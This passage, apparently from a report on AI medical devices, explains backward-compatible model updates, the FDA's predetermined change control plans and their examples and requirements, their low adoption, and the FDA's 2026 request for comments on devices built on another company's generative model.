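A larger *λ* (lambda) makes the new version more likely to preserve the old one's correct answers, but may make it less accurate overall. In tests on three datasets, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates by itself.

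A simulated test can detect this problem only if some participants are used to the old version. Newcomers have no outdated habits, so they might do well with an update that confuses current users. The test should also include plenty of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Existing users are most at risk in these cases, and a random sample may contain few of them. Telling users where the model has become worse, as well as its new overall accuracy, would probably help them adjust sooner, and the same test could check this.

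### Updating a device that is already on the US market

During development, a company can retrain its model between simulated tests as often as it likes. Once the FDA has authorized the product, a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. The exception is a change described in a predetermined change control plan, which the company includes in its original application and the FDA authorizes along with the device.

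The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a plan's three parts: a list of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The guidance covers three broad kinds of change. A company can retrain a model on new data to improve its accuracy for the same patients and the same type of input. It can make the software work with more equipment, such as other makes of scanner. It can also adapt the model to a subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA already authorized it. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

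The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical products:

| Product | Change a plan could cover | Change that would need a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside an agreed margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet set standards | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or directly by patients |
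| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for a group of patients with a certain condition | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

In the ventilator example, the plan covered the change, but the company could not use the reference standard it had promised. Clinicians' corrections could lead to the same problem if a company planned to test updates against independent readings but instead used model outlines that radiologists had corrected.

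#### What the company must decide in advance

For each change, the protocol should specify how the company will collect and label data, which parts of the model it may retrain, and what will trigger retraining. It should also specify the performance measures, the statistical tests and the results the new version must achieve. If a version fails and the company cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and must not release the version.

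The plan should also cover what happens after release, including how the company will inform users, monitor performance and, where appropriate, return to an earlier version. It has to state whether updates will be automatic or need human approval, and whether they will be the same at every hospital. The FDA will consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests limiting how far they can change the device. Retraining after every correction would therefore be possible in principle, but the company would have to justify it beforehand.

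Unlike the guidance itself, an authorized plan has legal force. A company that departs from it can make its device unlawful to sell.

Most of these requirements concern the model's standalone performance, but the FDA also asks companies to consider whether tests on stored data are enough or whether users need to interact with the updated device. This allows for a simulated test with clinicians but does not require one. A plan that sets only a minimum sensitivity for the model could allow the spine update above, which raises the model's sensitivity but lowers the team's.

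#### Few companies have used the plans

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis. They found that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and say the barriers are still unknown. One likely reason is that the final guidance came out only near the end of 2024.

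About three-quarters of the 43 plans described how the company would notify users of changes. Of those, 70% included changes to the labeling or instructions, but only 33% included a notice in the software. A radiologist who never rereads the instructions might not learn that the updated model fails on different cases.

#### Products built on another company's model

Change control plans suit a company that controls its own retraining, but a company whose product relies on someone else's language model may not know when or how that model will change. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change FDA policy. The comment period ended on October 19.

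According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for handling a change range from having the manufacturer document it internally to requiring FDA authorization before it takes effect, with change control plans as one option in between. The FDA also asked how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's model that affect safety, and whether regular retesting and clinicians' reviews of samples could make up for greater uncertainty at the time of authorization.
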